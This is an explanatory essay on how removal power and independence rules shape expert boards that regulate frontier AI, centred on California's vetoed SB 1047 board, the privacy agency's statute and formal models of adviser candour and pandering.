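# Removal power and independence in expert boards for frontier AI

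## What expert boards do, and what independence and removal mean

A member of a government's expert board on artificial intelligence can be legally required to take no instructions from anyone, even though the official who appointed them can dismiss them at any time without giving a reason. Both rules sometimes appear in the same section of a law, as in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a vetoed bill that would have created a Board of Frontier Models.

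Expert boards for frontier AI are groups of outside specialists whom a government appoints to make, approve or advise on rules for the most capable AI systems. Members often serve part-time while keeping a job at a university or elsewhere. Whether their judgement is their own depends partly on the duties the law gives them and partly on who can remove them, and legislators can decide the two separately.

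### Why governments want outside experts

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) places them within the wider class of foundation models, which take large amounts of data and computing power to build and can serve many uses. The standard for "most capable" shifts as models improve and is hard for a court to apply, so legislators often set a threshold based on the number of arithmetic operations used in training. California's transparency law of 2025, SB 53, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). That count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, according to the law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The European Union's threshold is ten times lower,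 at 10^25, and a general-purpose model above it faces extra duties because the law presumes that it has "high impact capabilities".

Fixed compute thresholds like these go out of date. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts the growth of frontier training compute at one doubling about every six months, or a factor of 350 million over 13 years, while the EU's threshold stays the same. If only the world's largest training run crosses a threshold today, then after three years at that pace the largest run would be 64 times the threshold, and the law would cover many models no longer considered frontier. A threshold can also miss capable models, because developers can now make a model more capable by letting it use more computing power when it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that this may weaken thresholds that count only training compute.

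So somebody has to adjust the threshold, and may eventually have to replace the measure it uses. Bommasani and colleagues want governments to have a way of doing both. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends the same for the thresholds that trigger audits, and uses pre-training compute, which regulators favoured early on, as an example of how a proxy can go wrong.

A legislature can do this work itself, but major legislation typically takes years, while the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month. California's legislators nevertheless kept the work for themselves when they wrote SB 53. According to a California State Assembly analysis, one of their concessions to the bill's opponents was to replace the Attorney General's power to adjust the law's coverage by regulation with yearly recommendations to the Legislature. Competent people still have to write those recommendations,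 so this approach also relies on experts.

Audits raise harder questions than thresholds do. Auditors need rules on what counts as checking a developer's safety work, and whoever writes those rules has to know which tests of dangerous capabilities are currently informative. At present, governments depend heavily on what companies tell them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that none of the jurisdictions it compared had an independent technical way to verify even the computing power that developers report.

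*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement SB 53, accepts that frontier companies hold much of the relevant expertise and argues that government bodies should be able to verify those companies' claims. It describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers: acting early may entrench ineffective policies, while waiting may leave society open to serious harm. In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey concludes that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes too quickly for prescriptive rules to keep up. He may well be right about rules, but government still needs expertise, because a disclosure about a model's risks is of little use if nobody there can understand it.

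Some of the work is judging danger without a formula. In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, named four outside experts to advise on his executive order on AI. *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026) lists the ideas before them, which include placing independent verifiers inside frontier companies and requiring an emergency shutoff for frontier models. The EU has a standing scientific panel of 60 experts. According to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, it held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which people had lost control of models. The agenda also covered recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its own successors. A civil servant without technical training is poorly placed to settle questions like these.

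### Boards that decide, approve or advise

A deciding board makes rules or rulings that bind people. The five members of the California Privacy Protection Agency's board, for example, adopt regulations under the state's consumer privacy law and can penalise businesses that break it. The agency's *Board Handbook* (2024) lets the board delegate a good deal of authority to its chair or executive director between meetings, but the board must keep rulemaking and the resolution of enforcement cases for itself.

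An approving board holds a narrower power. Another body, usually a government agency, writes the rule, which takes effect only if the board consents. California's proposed frontier board was of this type. Such a board can block a rule, and it can probably bargain over the content too, because an agency that needs its consent has reason to consult it before drafting. But it cannot propose a rule itself, so it can approve a stricter rule only if the agency proposes one.

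An advisory-only board makes recommendations that nobody is bound to follow. Newsom's four experts are in this position, as are the members of most federal advisory committees in the United States. A board's name is a poor guide to its role. Marchsteiner points out in *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, a study for Congress, that such committees may be called task forces, panels, commissions, councils or boards while serving the same practical purpose.

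Under *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (eCFR, 2025), a US federal regulation, a committee that mainly makes or implements government decisions counts as operational and falls outside the federal advisory committee law. If it later becomes mainly advisory, the law may apply. A committee can have both advisory and non-advisory functions, so its charter must specify the authority for any non-advisory ones.

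The EU's scientific panel is advisory, but it has more power than most advisers because it can force officials to make a decision. By majority vote, its members can send a "qualified alert" about a model's risks to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires the AI Office to process a complete alert within two weeks and either take measures or close it. The panel has no say in which of these the office chooses.

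These differences in power matter for removal. An appointing authority (the governor, minister or legislative leader who fills a seat) can ignore advice it dislikes. If it dislikes how a deciding or approving board votes, it has to change the members or the law.

### Four kinds of independence

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke describes an uneasy balance. Governments need scientific assessments that fit political realities, and scientists need freedom from political influence if their assessments are to be credible. That freedom is usually called "independence", but the word covers several different protections. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that studies how governments regulate, counts five dimensions of independence for regulators in general, which Armiento lists as role clarity, transparency and accountability,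 financial independence, independence of leadership, and staff behaviour. For members of an expert board, a slightly different division is useful, into four protections that legislators can each grant or withhold.

An independence clause provides **independence from instructions**. Under Article 68 of the EU's AI Act, the experts on the scientific panel "shall neither seek nor take instructions from anyone". Members of California's privacy board have nearly the same duty, and must also remain free of external influence, "whether direct or indirect". A clause like this plainly rules out an order from the governor's office. It does much less to stop a member from guessing what the governor would like and voting accordingly, because no one has given an instruction.

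**Independence from financial interests** means independence from the industry the board deals with. Rules that protect it do not protect members from the government. An expert on the EU panel may not be employed by an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, and must declare relevant interests, including those of close family. For a year after leaving, members of California's privacy board may not take a job with a business that faced enforcement action under the privacy law during their tenure or in the five years before their appointment. For two years after leaving, they may not represent anyone for pay in a matter before the privacy agency.

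**Independence from the appointing authority** comes mainly from secure tenure, which means that those who appoint members cannot easily remove them. Selection also matters, because a government that chooses loyal members will rarely need to dismiss them. The OECD's *Governance of sector regulators*, which covers energy, communications, transport and water, found that on average only 46% of regulators had an independent panel involved in nominating their leaders. In electronic communications, governments nominated the leaders of 59% of regulators with no such panel.

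**Independence in budget, staff and access to information** determines whether members can do their work. According to The Regulatory Review's *Building Independent and Accountable Regulators* (2022), about a quarter of the regulators in an OECD study needed the executive's permission to recruit, and over a quarter could have their budgets changed during the year without legislative approval. For a board on frontier AI, access to information is probably the most important of these, because a few companies hold so much of it.

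California's privacy board and the EU's scientific panel show that a body can have one kind of independence and lack another. Both have an independence clause and limits on outside interests. The Californian board also appoints its own executive director, who manages the agency's staff, and each member is entitled to any information the agency gives the chair. But the official or committee that appointed a Californian board member can remove that member without cause.

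An expert on the EU panel is harder to dismiss than a Californian board member but far more dependent on officials for the facts. EU experts serve two-year terms, and the Commission can dismiss them early only on a few listed grounds. But the AI Office and the Commission's in-house research centre provide the secretariat, and the Commission chooses who works on each task after consulting the panel's chair. The panel also cannot demand documents from an AI company. To request one, a member acting as rapporteur for a task must first win the backing of a third of the panel and then show that a refusal would prevent the work. The AI Office may still refuse the request, but it must give reasons.

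In the OECD's figures for utility regulators, more independent regulators tended to have more accountability measures as well. That gives little support to the usual worry that nobody could hold experts to account if they had all four kinds of independence. A correlation among bodies that set energy and water prices cannot settle the matter for AI, but it suggests that a government can have both independence and accountability.

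### At-will removal, for-cause protection and terms of office

At-will removal means dismissal at any time without a stated reason. Statutes usually provide for it by saying that a member serves "at the pleasure of" someone. For example, the privacy agency's handbook explains that its executive director serves at the pleasure of the board, which may dismiss the director "with or without cause". The board's own members can likewise be dismissed at will by those above them.

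For-cause protection limits dismissal to listed reasons, such as neglect of duty or misconduct. How much it protects experts depends on what the list includes and who applies it. The Commission may dismiss an expert from the EU panel if the expert no longer meets the conditions on independence and confidentiality. Disagreement with the AI Office is not a ground for dismissal, but the Commission or the AI Office judges, at least initially, whether an expert has broken the conditions.

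A fixed term is a set period of office, but it does not by itself prevent earlier dismissal. A member with a five-year term and no for-cause protection can be out of office in a week. A maximum term provides even less security. Members of California's privacy board may serve no longer than eight consecutive years, but this limit does not guarantee them any minimum period of service. Short renewable terms can also weaken independence. Officials who cannot dismiss an EU expert over an unwelcome opinion can wait at most two years for the term to end and then decline to renew the appointment.

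Staggered terms end in different years, so that one appointing authority cannot fill every seat at once. If a board has six seats with six-year terms, and one term ends each year, a new governor who fills each seat as its term ends will not have chosen a majority until the fourth year. Staggering no longer prevents a quick takeover if the governor can remove members at will, because the governor could then replace all six in the first week.

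Tenure also protects members only as long as the board exists. A federal advisory committee in the United States ends automatically after two years unless its statute provides otherwise or the government renews it. The President or the agency head can end it sooner if they decide that it has fulfilled its purpose or is no longer carrying it out.

In United States constitutional law, the meanings of "executive power" and "officer" affect how much Congress can protect officials from removal. Both terms matter in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court case about the President's power to dismiss members of a federal commission. Executive power is the power to carry out the laws, and the Constitution gives it to the President. An officer holds a continuing federal position with significant authority, and an inferior officer is supervised by a higher officer who ranks below the President.

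## California's proposed Board of Frontier Models

The constitutional limits on protecting federal officers from removal do not apply to state boards, so federal law allowed California's legislators to protect members of the Board of Frontier Models from dismissal. SB 1047, the 2024 bill that proposed the board, gave members a strict duty of independence but no such protection.

SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety protocol, build in the ability to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. The bill left much of the detail to a state agency, whose rules could take effect only with the board's approval.

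### Seats, duties and powers

Section 11547.6 of the California Legislature's SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), describes the board. Three authorities appoint its nine members.

| Appointing authority | Seats | Required background | Senate confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor | 5 | One each from the open-source community, the AI industry, weapons of mass destruction, AI safety, and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure | Yes |
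| Speaker of the Assembly | 2 | Academics with expertise in AI | No |
| Senate Rules Committee | 2 | None stated | No |

The Speaker leads the Assembly, California's lower house, and the leader of the Senate chairs the Rules Committee.

Members had to be free of "direct and indirect external influence" and could not "seek or take instructions from another", which, read literally, includes the governor. They could not do paid or unpaid work incompatible with their duties. They also could not hold a financial stake in any organisation the board regulated, whether on appointment or while serving. This ban is in some tension with reserving a seat for the AI industry.

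The next paragraph of the bill has each member serve "at the pleasure of the member's appointing authority", for no more than eight consecutive years. Omitting the at-pleasure wording would probably have changed nothing, because California law already treats an office with no fixed term as held at pleasure. For example, a register of appointments from the California Governor's Office (2026) cites this general rule (Government Code section 1301) for the nine members of a commission that protects Native American sacred sites. To protect the board's members from dismissal at will, the drafters would have had to add a fixed term and a list of grounds for removal.

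The bill's drafters had examples to copy in existing California law. One is the state board that oversees safe digging around buried pipes and cables, whose members serve staggered four-year terms. The governor may remove an appointee for incompetence or misconduct on the board's recommendation (Public.Law, *Government Code section 4216.14*).

The Board of Frontier Models would also have had an executive officer, whom the governor could appoint with the Senate's consent and dismiss at will. This officer would have been the board's "administrative head" and performed whatever functions its work required. The bill gave the members no staff of their own, no budget and no right to see documents. Most of what they learned about a draft rule would therefore have come from an official the governor could dismiss or from the agency that wrote the draft.

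That agency was the Government Operations Agency, which runs much of the state's internal administration and whose secretary the governor appoints. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, it had to issue regulations updating the compute thresholds, binding rules for the yearly audits, and guidance on preventing unreasonable risks. The factors it had to consider for the thresholds included the computing power behind models that had proved likely to cause serious harm, similar federal thresholds, and the views of academics, industry and the open-source community. The guidance and audit rules had to be at least consistent with guidance from the US AI Safety Institute and the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

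The board was more than an adviser, because rules could not take effect without its approval. Its approval was required even for guidance, which agencies can usually publish on their own authority. The bill set no deadline for the board to vote and did not treat silence as consent, so the board could have blocked a rule by never meeting.

### The arithmetic of dismissal

The governor would appoint five of the nine members, so if those five voted together they could approve or block any rule, whatever the legislature's four appointees thought. But if the legislature's four also voted together, they would need only one of the governor's appointees to side with them to pass a rule the governor opposed or defeat one the governor wanted.

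At-will removal matters most for that one expert. In the first case, the governor can block the rule by dismissing the dissenter, which leaves four votes in favour, one short of a majority of nine. In the second case, the governor has to dismiss the dissenter and appoint someone more likely to support the rule to get it passed.

A replacement could start work quickly. Allen Matkins' *Confirmation In California* (2018) explains that the governor's appointees take office before the Senate confirms them and can serve for up to 365 days while they wait. Even if the Senate rejects an appointee, the seat may not empty at once, since the provision on confirmations in FindLaw's *California Code, Government Code* includes a 60-day period after a refusal. The governor could therefore dismiss a member and have a new one voting at the next meeting, for which California's open-meetings law normally requires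 ten days' notice. The Senate might not confirm the new member until months after they had cast an important vote, or might never do so.

A governor who preferred no rules could dismiss all five appointees and leave their seats empty, reducing the board to the legislature's four appointees. SB 1047 contains no quorum rule, but under California's Civil Code, when a law gives authority jointly to three or more officers, a majority of them may exercise it. If that means a majority of the nine seats, the remaining four members could approve nothing. If it means a majority of the members then in office, three of the four would be enough, and the legislature's appointees would control the board. The first reading seems more natural for a board that "shall be composed of nine members", though an explicit quorum rule in the bill would have removed the ambiguity.

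The proposal also set no deadline for the governor to fill an empty seat. At the California Energy Commission, the governor has 30 days to fill a vacancy, after which the Senate Rules Committee may fill it, according to the commission's *Commissioner's Term of Office*. The same page quotes a general state rule that officers whose terms have expired stay on until a successor qualifies. That rule would not have helped dismissed members of the frontier board, because their terms would not have expired.

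The Senate could also have removed the governor's appointees by declining to confirm them, as it recently did with two parole commissioners. Wolffe (2026), in *Two California parole board members were quietly ousted*, reports that in June 2026 the Senate's leader, Monique Limón, shelved the reappointments of Patricia Cassady, who had been on the parole board for nine years, and Teal Kozel. The two had approved the release of two men serving life sentences for sex crimes against children, which caused a public backlash. Limón's committee considered five other commissioners but left these two out, which ended their service and spared Democratic senators a difficult public vote.

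Members of the frontier board would have been less exposed to this than parole commissioners are. They would not have had fixed terms or come up for reappointment, so the Senate would probably have had one opportunity, in a member's first year. But if members had taken office when the board was due to begin, in January 2026, that year would have included the first round of regulations. The Rules Committee would have had some influence over seven of the nine members during that year, counting its own two seats.

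### What would have happened without approved rules

Vacancies on the board would not have suspended SB 1047 or any of the duties it placed on developers. If vacancies had kept the agency from adopting a new threshold by 1 January 2027, the original 2024 definition would have stayed in force until it adopted one. That definition set thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million for a new model, and three times 10^25 operations and $10 million for a fine-tuned version of one.

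As computing became cheaper, a freeze on the main operations threshold would have hurt mainly developers who wanted it raised. The agency could change only the number of operations, because the statute fixed the dollar amounts and let them rise only with inflation. Suppose that 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million, and that the price of computing then halves. A model that takes 10^26 operations now costs $50 million and falls outside the law, which covers only models that take more than 2 × 10^26. Lowering the operations threshold would bring in no new models, because they would still fall below the dollar floor, while raising it above 2 × 10^26 would exempt some models. The agency could therefore have used its power over the threshold only to narrow the law.

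The annual audits were due to begin in January 2026, a year before the first audit rules, and would have continued even if those rules were never issued. Auditors would have had to follow "best practices", but no binding state rules would have defined a proper audit. Because the developer would have chosen and paid the auditor, missing audit rules might well have done more damage than an out-of-date threshold.

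A governor could also have caused a freeze without replacing any board members, by having the agency propose nothing. The agency would have broken its legal duty to issue yearly regulations, and someone might have sued, but the board would have had nothing to vote on. With removal power, the governor could also have pushed through a rule that the board's experts thought was bad. The approval requirement made sense as a check on the agency, but the governor controlled both the agency and the tenure of a majority of the board.

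### The privacy agency's statute as the model

Much of the section's wording comes from the law that governs the California Privacy Protection Agency, which voters created in 2020. That law's independence clause, as printed in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, matches SB 1047's almost word for word. Both texts ban incompatible occupations, "whether gainful or not". The privacy law's removal clause, also in FindLaw, differs from SB 1047's by only a few words and has the same limit of eight consecutive years.

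The independence wording is older than either Californian text. Article 52 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation uses nearly the same phrases for the heads of Europe's data protection authorities, but Article 53 allows their dismissal only for serious misconduct or if they no longer meet the conditions for the job. Californians adopted the duty of independence without this protection against dismissal, and SB 1047's drafters then copied their version.

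The privacy board was nevertheless better protected than the frontier board would have been, because the law divides its appointments among four authorities. Justia's *2020 California Code* (2020) gives two of the five seats, including the chair, to the governor and one each to the Attorney General, the Senate Rules Committee and the Speaker. If a governor dismissed both appointees, the remaining three members would still be a majority. No single official can stop the privacy board from working or control its votes. SB 1047 would have applied the same removal clause to a board on which one official filled a majority of the seats.

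SB 1047 was also weaker than the privacy law in other ways. The privacy board chooses and dismisses its own executive director and writes its own regulations, while the frontier board would have had an officer chosen by the governor and could only have accepted or rejected an agency's drafts. SB 1047 also lacked the privacy law's right to information and its limits on the jobs members can take after leaving. The bill's ban on financial interests was more explicit than anything in the privacy law's list of members' duties, but it ended when a member left, so an expert could have approved audit rules and joined an AI company a month later.

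### The removal of Vinhcent Le

At least one appointing authority appears to have used the privacy law's removal clause. Vinhcent Le, the member who lost his seat, was leading the agency's work on AI. The then Speaker, Anthony Rendon, had appointed Le, a technology lawyer, to the first board, according to the California Attorney General's *California Officials Announce California Privacy Protection Agency Board Appointments*. Le led the drafting of rules on automated decision-making, which would have required businesses to assess the risks of AI-like systems and, in some cases, let people opt out of them.

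Le was still a member on 27 January 2025, according to the transcript of a board meeting that day (California Privacy Protection Agency, 2025). In April, unions and privacy groups wrote in an open letter that he had been "unceremoniously removed from his position" in January (TechEquity, 2025). If both dates are right, he lost the seat within days of the meeting. The letter gives no official reason, and the law did not require the Speaker to have one. The new Speaker, Robert Rivas, appointed Brandie Nonnecke, a technology policy researcher at the University of California, to the board (CITRIS, *Nonnecke named to state privacy protection agency board*).

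In May 2025 the board voted unanimously to narrow the draft, according to LAist's *California regulator weakens AI rules*. The new version no longer covered behavioural advertising and dropped the phrase "artificial intelligence". The agency's staff estimated that first-year compliance costs would fall from $834 million to $143 million, and that 90% of the businesses originally covered would no longer have to comply.

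The removal may not have caused the retreat. Justin Kloczko of the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog comes close to saying it did in CalMatters' *California’s battle over data privacy and algorithm protections reaches a crossroads* (2025), where he calls it a "very questionable dismissal" and links it to a shift away from the agency's pro-consumer mission. But the vote was unanimous, so Le's vote alone could not have saved the stricter rules. The agency was also under heavy pressure from elsewhere. Businesses and their associations had supplied 90% of the comments on the draft, 18 legislators had asked the agency to start again, and its executive director had left. Nonnecke did not obviously side with industry either. At the May meeting, she worried that companies might end up "writing the exam by which they're graded".

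A new Speaker may have wanted his own appointee. Rivas has since changed the seat's holder again, appointing Nicole Ozer in December 2025, according to CalPrivacy, as the agency is now called. She was the third person to hold the seat in a single year. Le's removal may still have mattered more than the loss of one vote, because the member who leads the drafting can shape a rule long before anyone votes on it. It is also impossible to tell from a unanimous vote whether having just seen a colleague removed affected the remaining members.

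Governor Newsom tried to influence the agency without removing anyone. In April 2025 he wrote to it that he agreed with critics who thought the rules exceeded its authority, and he supported a proposal to cut them back. The independence clause does not forbid a governor to express an opinion, and members were free to follow his if they found his argument persuasive. But he could dismiss two of the five members, including the chair. Under SB 1047, a similar letter would have gone to a board on which he could dismiss five of the nine members.

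### From the Frontier Model Division to SB 53

Early versions of SB 1047 relied on a new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, in California's Department of Technology. By the summer of 2024, the bill had moved the division to the Government Operations Agency and put a board above it. Under the 3 July text, the governor would appoint three of the board's five members, one each from the open-source community, industry and academia, and the Speaker and the Senate Rules Committee would appoint one each.

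The July board would have directly supervised the division, which was to review developers' yearly safety certifications, publish anonymised incident reports, charge fees, update the compute thresholds and write guidance. The division was also to appoint two advisory committees, one on open-source AI and one to tell the governor when an AI emergency might need a formal proclamation. Supervising this work would have given the board's members some control over what the regulator worked on and what they themselves knew.

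The July text had no independence clause for those members, no ban on financial interests, and no rule on terms or removal. Later amendments added all three before the Legislature passed the final bill at the end of August. They also abolished the board's regulatory division, gave its rulemaking to the Government Operations Agency, and left the board with the power to approve the rules.

The four extra seats improved the board's expertise by adding specialists in weapons, AI safety and cybersecurity. They hardly changed the balance of power, since the governor would still appoint a majority, with five of nine seats instead of three of five. The power to appoint academics moved from the governor, who would have filled one seat, to the Speaker, who would fill two.

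Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His main objection was that it singled out models by their size and cost, even though smaller models might be just as dangerous and much of the risk depended on how people used a model. The board members' security of tenure was not the deciding issue.

SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, does not create a board. It also drops the mandatory annual audits, so no one has to write rules for them. The Department of Technology must review the law's definitions and make yearly recommendations to the Legislature, with the first due by 1 January 2027. SB 1047 had declared its board independent of this department, whose director the governor appoints. The department must consider outside views, but its recommendations don't need approval from an expert panel.

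Under SB 53, the compute threshold stays at 10^26 unless the Legislature amends the law. It would have stayed there under SB 1047 only if the agency was inactive or the board was unable to approve anything. A governor can no longer get a different threshold by replacing experts, but can still veto a bill that would change it.

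## How the threat of dismissal changes advice

A governor who can dismiss five of a board's nine members may influence its advice without dismissing anyone. Members know about this power, and some will soften findings that the governor would dislike. If they don't, the governor can replace the dissenters. Experts who insist on speaking candidly may anticipate this and decline to serve.

Dismissal at will may still be justified. If nobody can remove a board's members, the public has no easy remedy if their advice is wrong, biased or out of date.

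### When a member speaks candidly

Suppose a board member concludes that a new AI model is dangerous and knows that the governor would rather hear that it is safe. The member will report the danger candidly if

V > Δp × C

Here V is the value the member places on candour, including a clear conscience, the respect of colleagues and the chance of better policy. Δp is the amount by which candour raises the probability of dismissal, and C is the member's loss if dismissed. If a blunt report raises the chance of dismissal from 5% to 30%, and the member would find dismissal as bad as losing $40,000, the expected loss from candour is a quarter of $40,000, or $10,000. The member will speak plainly if V is more than $10,000 and soften the finding if it is less. The member can soften it without lying, by choosing a milder adjective, calling for further study, or leaving the question off the agenda.

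A part-time adviser with a university job has much less to lose from dismissal than a full-time regulator. But the adviser would still lose access to confidential information and influence over the next decision. An expert with no interest in money or status might mind that loss more than anyone, and might keep quiet about concerns with one model to keep a say in decisions about later ones.

The threat of dismissal gives board members a reason to soften their advice only if candid advice makes dismissal more likely. A member who expects a new governor to dismiss the whole board next month, whatever anyone says, has little reason to soften anything. The dismissal of a whole board is therefore weak evidence that its members had been holding back. It may affect their successors more, because they have seen how the authority treats a board.

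For-cause protection reduces Δp by making it unlawful to dismiss a member for disagreeing. An independence clause leaves both Δp and C unchanged. It may raise V a little, since a member who softens a finding under pressure is then breaking a legal duty, but it would be hard to prove in court why a member chose mild wording.

Replacing dissenters would change the board's advice even if every member were candid and none feared dismissal, because different people would be giving it.

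Nobody knows how large the effect on recruitment is, because governments don't publish lists of the people who turned them down. An expert with a high V can expect either to compromise or to lose the seat, so the seat is worth less to them than to someone who already agrees with the governor. The pool of candidates would then tilt towards such people before anyone had served. But some outspoken experts may want the platform and not much mind being dismissed.

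### What the public loses

Softened reports make expert advice less reliable. Suppose that 20% of new models are dangerous and that experts can always tell which ones. If they report everything they see, no model they call safe is dangerous.

Now suppose that half of the experts who see danger report "safe". Out of 1,000 models, 200 are dangerous, and experts report 100 of those as safe, along with the 800 that are safe. Of the 900 models with a "safe" report, 100 are dangerous, so the chance of danger after a "safe" report rises from 0 to about 11%. If only a quarter of the experts who see danger report "safe", the chance is about 6%. If all of them do, it is 20%, the same as before any report.

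A regulator that knows about the softening can discount "safe" reports, but it cannot tell which 100 of the 900 are dangerous, so it would have to test all 900 again or accept the risk. A regulator that doesn't know is worse off, because it will treat an 11% risk as zero.

Experts could also face pressure to overstate danger, since a governor who had campaigned against AI companies might welcome alarming reports. If half of the experts who saw a safe model called it dangerous, there would be 400 false reports of danger alongside the 200 correct ones, and only a third of "danger" reports would be right.

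Voting reduces the problem if members choose independently. Suppose all nine members of a board see that a model is dangerous, and each has a 30% chance of calling it safe anyway. A majority will then call it safe only about 10% of the time, and the chance that a model the board calls safe is actually dangerous falls to roughly 2.4%. But members are not independent if one official can dismiss them. On the board that SB 1047 proposed, the governor's five appointees would have formed a majority, and pressure that moved one of them would probably have moved others.

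### The case for removal at will

Expert panels sometimes make mistakes, and the members involved may have done nothing that would permit their removal under a for-cause rule. The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), a panel of outside experts, advises the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on vaccines. In 1997, eight of its members voted on guidelines for Rotashield, a rotavirus vaccine that later left the market because of severe side effects. Four of the eight had financial ties to companies developing other rotavirus vaccines. In 2009, government inspectors found omissions in 97% of committee members' conflict-of-interest forms.

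Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, used both examples in a June 2025 article that his department, HHS, republished. He accepted that most of ACIP's members probably meant to serve the public, and blamed "industry-aligned incentives and paradigms". Whether or not he was right about vaccines, his general point is strong. Sharing a field's mistaken assumption isn't misconduct, so a government that may dismiss board members only for misconduct has to wait for their terms to end. Frontier AI is a small field in which many of the leading experts have worked for the same few companies or taken their money, so a board's members could easily share a mistaken assumption.

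Members can also fall behind. An expert who understood the best tests of dangerous capabilities when appointed may not understand the best ones two years later, and that ignorance is hard to describe as neglect of duty. Other members stop doing the work. An idle member wastes a seat on an advisory board, but if the board has approval power, enough absences can block every rule. Proving neglect in court could take longer than the rest of the member's term.

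There is also a democratic argument for removal power. Voters can fairly blame a governor for a board's decisions only if the governor could have done something about them. Without removal power, an outgoing government that fills seats in its last months can bind its successor for years. A legislature may also be willing to give more power to a board whose members can be dismissed, though this is more a guess than a finding.

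These arguments assume that the appointing authority can tell a member who does poor work from one whose conclusions are unwelcome. A governor can see that a member has missed six meetings, but it is much harder to judge whether a member has misread the evidence on a model's ability to help make a biological weapon, and the governor set up the board because the state lacked that expertise. A governor who can't assess the work will tend to judge it by whether the conclusion is welcome.

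### Accountability and pandering

Economists have studied this problem most carefully for elected officials. *The Politician and the Judge* (Maskin and Tirole, 2004) compares decisions by the public itself, by officials who face re-election ("politicians") and by officials who don't ("judges"). Elections let the public remove officials with the wrong aims and discipline the rest. But the need to win re-election may also lead officials to do what is popular when they know it is wrong, and to give too little weight to minorities' welfare.

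The basic model has two periods, and in each the official chooses between two options. One option is more popular because the public thinks it is more likely to be right. The official knows which option is right. Most officials share the public's aims, but some want the opposite, and voters can't tell them apart directly. Officials care about leaving behind the policy they believe in and about staying in office. Voters see what the official chose in the first period and vote before they learn whether it was right.

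Officials' choices depend on how much they want to keep the job. If they care more about policy than office, each chooses the option they prefer. Voters then re-elect those who chose the popular option, since officials who share the public's aims are somewhat more likely to have chosen it. If they care more about office, they all choose the popular option in the first period, so voters learn nothing about which officials share their aims.

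Suppose, for illustration, that the popular option is right 60% of the time and 80% of officials share the public's aims. A judge is then right 80% of the time in each period. A politician who cares mainly about policy is also right 80% of the time in the first period, and elections raise that to about 83% in the second. A politician who cares mainly about office is right only 60% of the time in the first period and 80% in the second. In this example, accountability can raise accuracy in a given period by about 3 percentage points or lower it by 20, compared with the judge.

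If the popular option is instead right 90% of the time and only 60% of officials have the right aims, pandering raises the chance that the first decision is right from 60% to 90%. In that case, though, the public might as well decide for itself.

Maskin and Tirole conclude that decision-makers should not face re-election when the public knows little about the right choice, information is costly, and feedback on decisions comes slowly. They think technical decisions often meet these conditions, and some of a frontier AI board's decisions would. If the board set a compute threshold too high, people might notice within a year as capable models fell outside the rules. But if it wrongly judged that a model could not help anyone build a weapon, people might not find out until someone had built one.

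The model doesn't fit boards exactly, because a board member who serves at will has to please a governor, not the electorate. A governor has staff and can ask for briefings, so may be a better judge than the average voter. But donors, allies and the need to win an election may also lead a governor to want a wrong answer. If members pander to the governor, their advice will reflect those interests as well as the governor's knowledge.

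### Advisers who protect their reputations

An adviser may hold back even when nobody can dismiss them. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, models an adviser who has useful information and wants exactly what the decision-maker wants, but the decision-maker suspects that the adviser might be biased towards one option.

In Morris's model, the world is in one of two states, and an adviser receives an informative but imperfect signal about which one. An unbiased adviser wants the decision to fit the facts, while a biased one always wants the same option. After acting on the advice, the decision-maker learns the true state, revises their opinion of the adviser and consults them again on a second decision. Morris gives the example of a social scientist whose evidence points against affirmative action. If the scientist reports this, the policymaker may think the scientist is racist and ignore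 their later advice.

An honest adviser therefore has a reason to lie. If the second decision matters enough, the adviser will avoid recommending the suspect option even when the evidence supports it. A biased adviser who wants to pass for an honest one has the same reason to avoid it. Both then give the same advice whatever they know, so the decision-maker learns nothing from it. In the repeated version of the game, the honest adviser's concern for reputation is entirely unselfish because, as Morris explains, they care about it only so that good advice will affect later decisions.

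On an AI board, a member from industry who found a model safe might still call it dangerous so as not to look captured by the industry, and a member from a safety organisation might call a dangerous model safe so as not to look alarmist. Members may also want to impress an audience that rewards defiance, so an unpopular opinion isn't proof of honesty.

For-cause protection wouldn't solve this problem. The decision-maker in Morris's model doesn't dismiss anyone, and a government could still stop listening to a member it couldn't dismiss. Removal power probably makes the problem worse, because an adviser who looks biased then loses their seat as well as their influence.

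### What a record of dismissals can reveal

Governments usually dismiss advisers after an election, when they already disagree with them and are changing policy in other ways. If advice then changes, some of the change may come from new members, new evidence or different questions from the government, rather than from the threat of dismissal. Researchers on central banks can compare many governors across many countries, but mass dismissals of expert panels are much rarer.

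Softened advice is even harder to study because it leaves no record. A report toned down out of fear looks the same as one whose author really held the milder view. A board that never loses a member may be free of pressure or may have given in to it completely. Researchers can therefore learn a fair amount about replacement from real cases and something about resignations, but very little about softening.

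### The dismissal of the US vaccine advisers

On 9 June 2025, Kennedy dismissed all 17 members of ACIP. Joe Biden's administration had appointed all of them, including 13 in 2024, and HHS (2025) accused it of trying to "lock in public health ideology". The department made the democratic argument for removal, saying that the new administration would otherwise have had to wait until 2028 to choose a majority.

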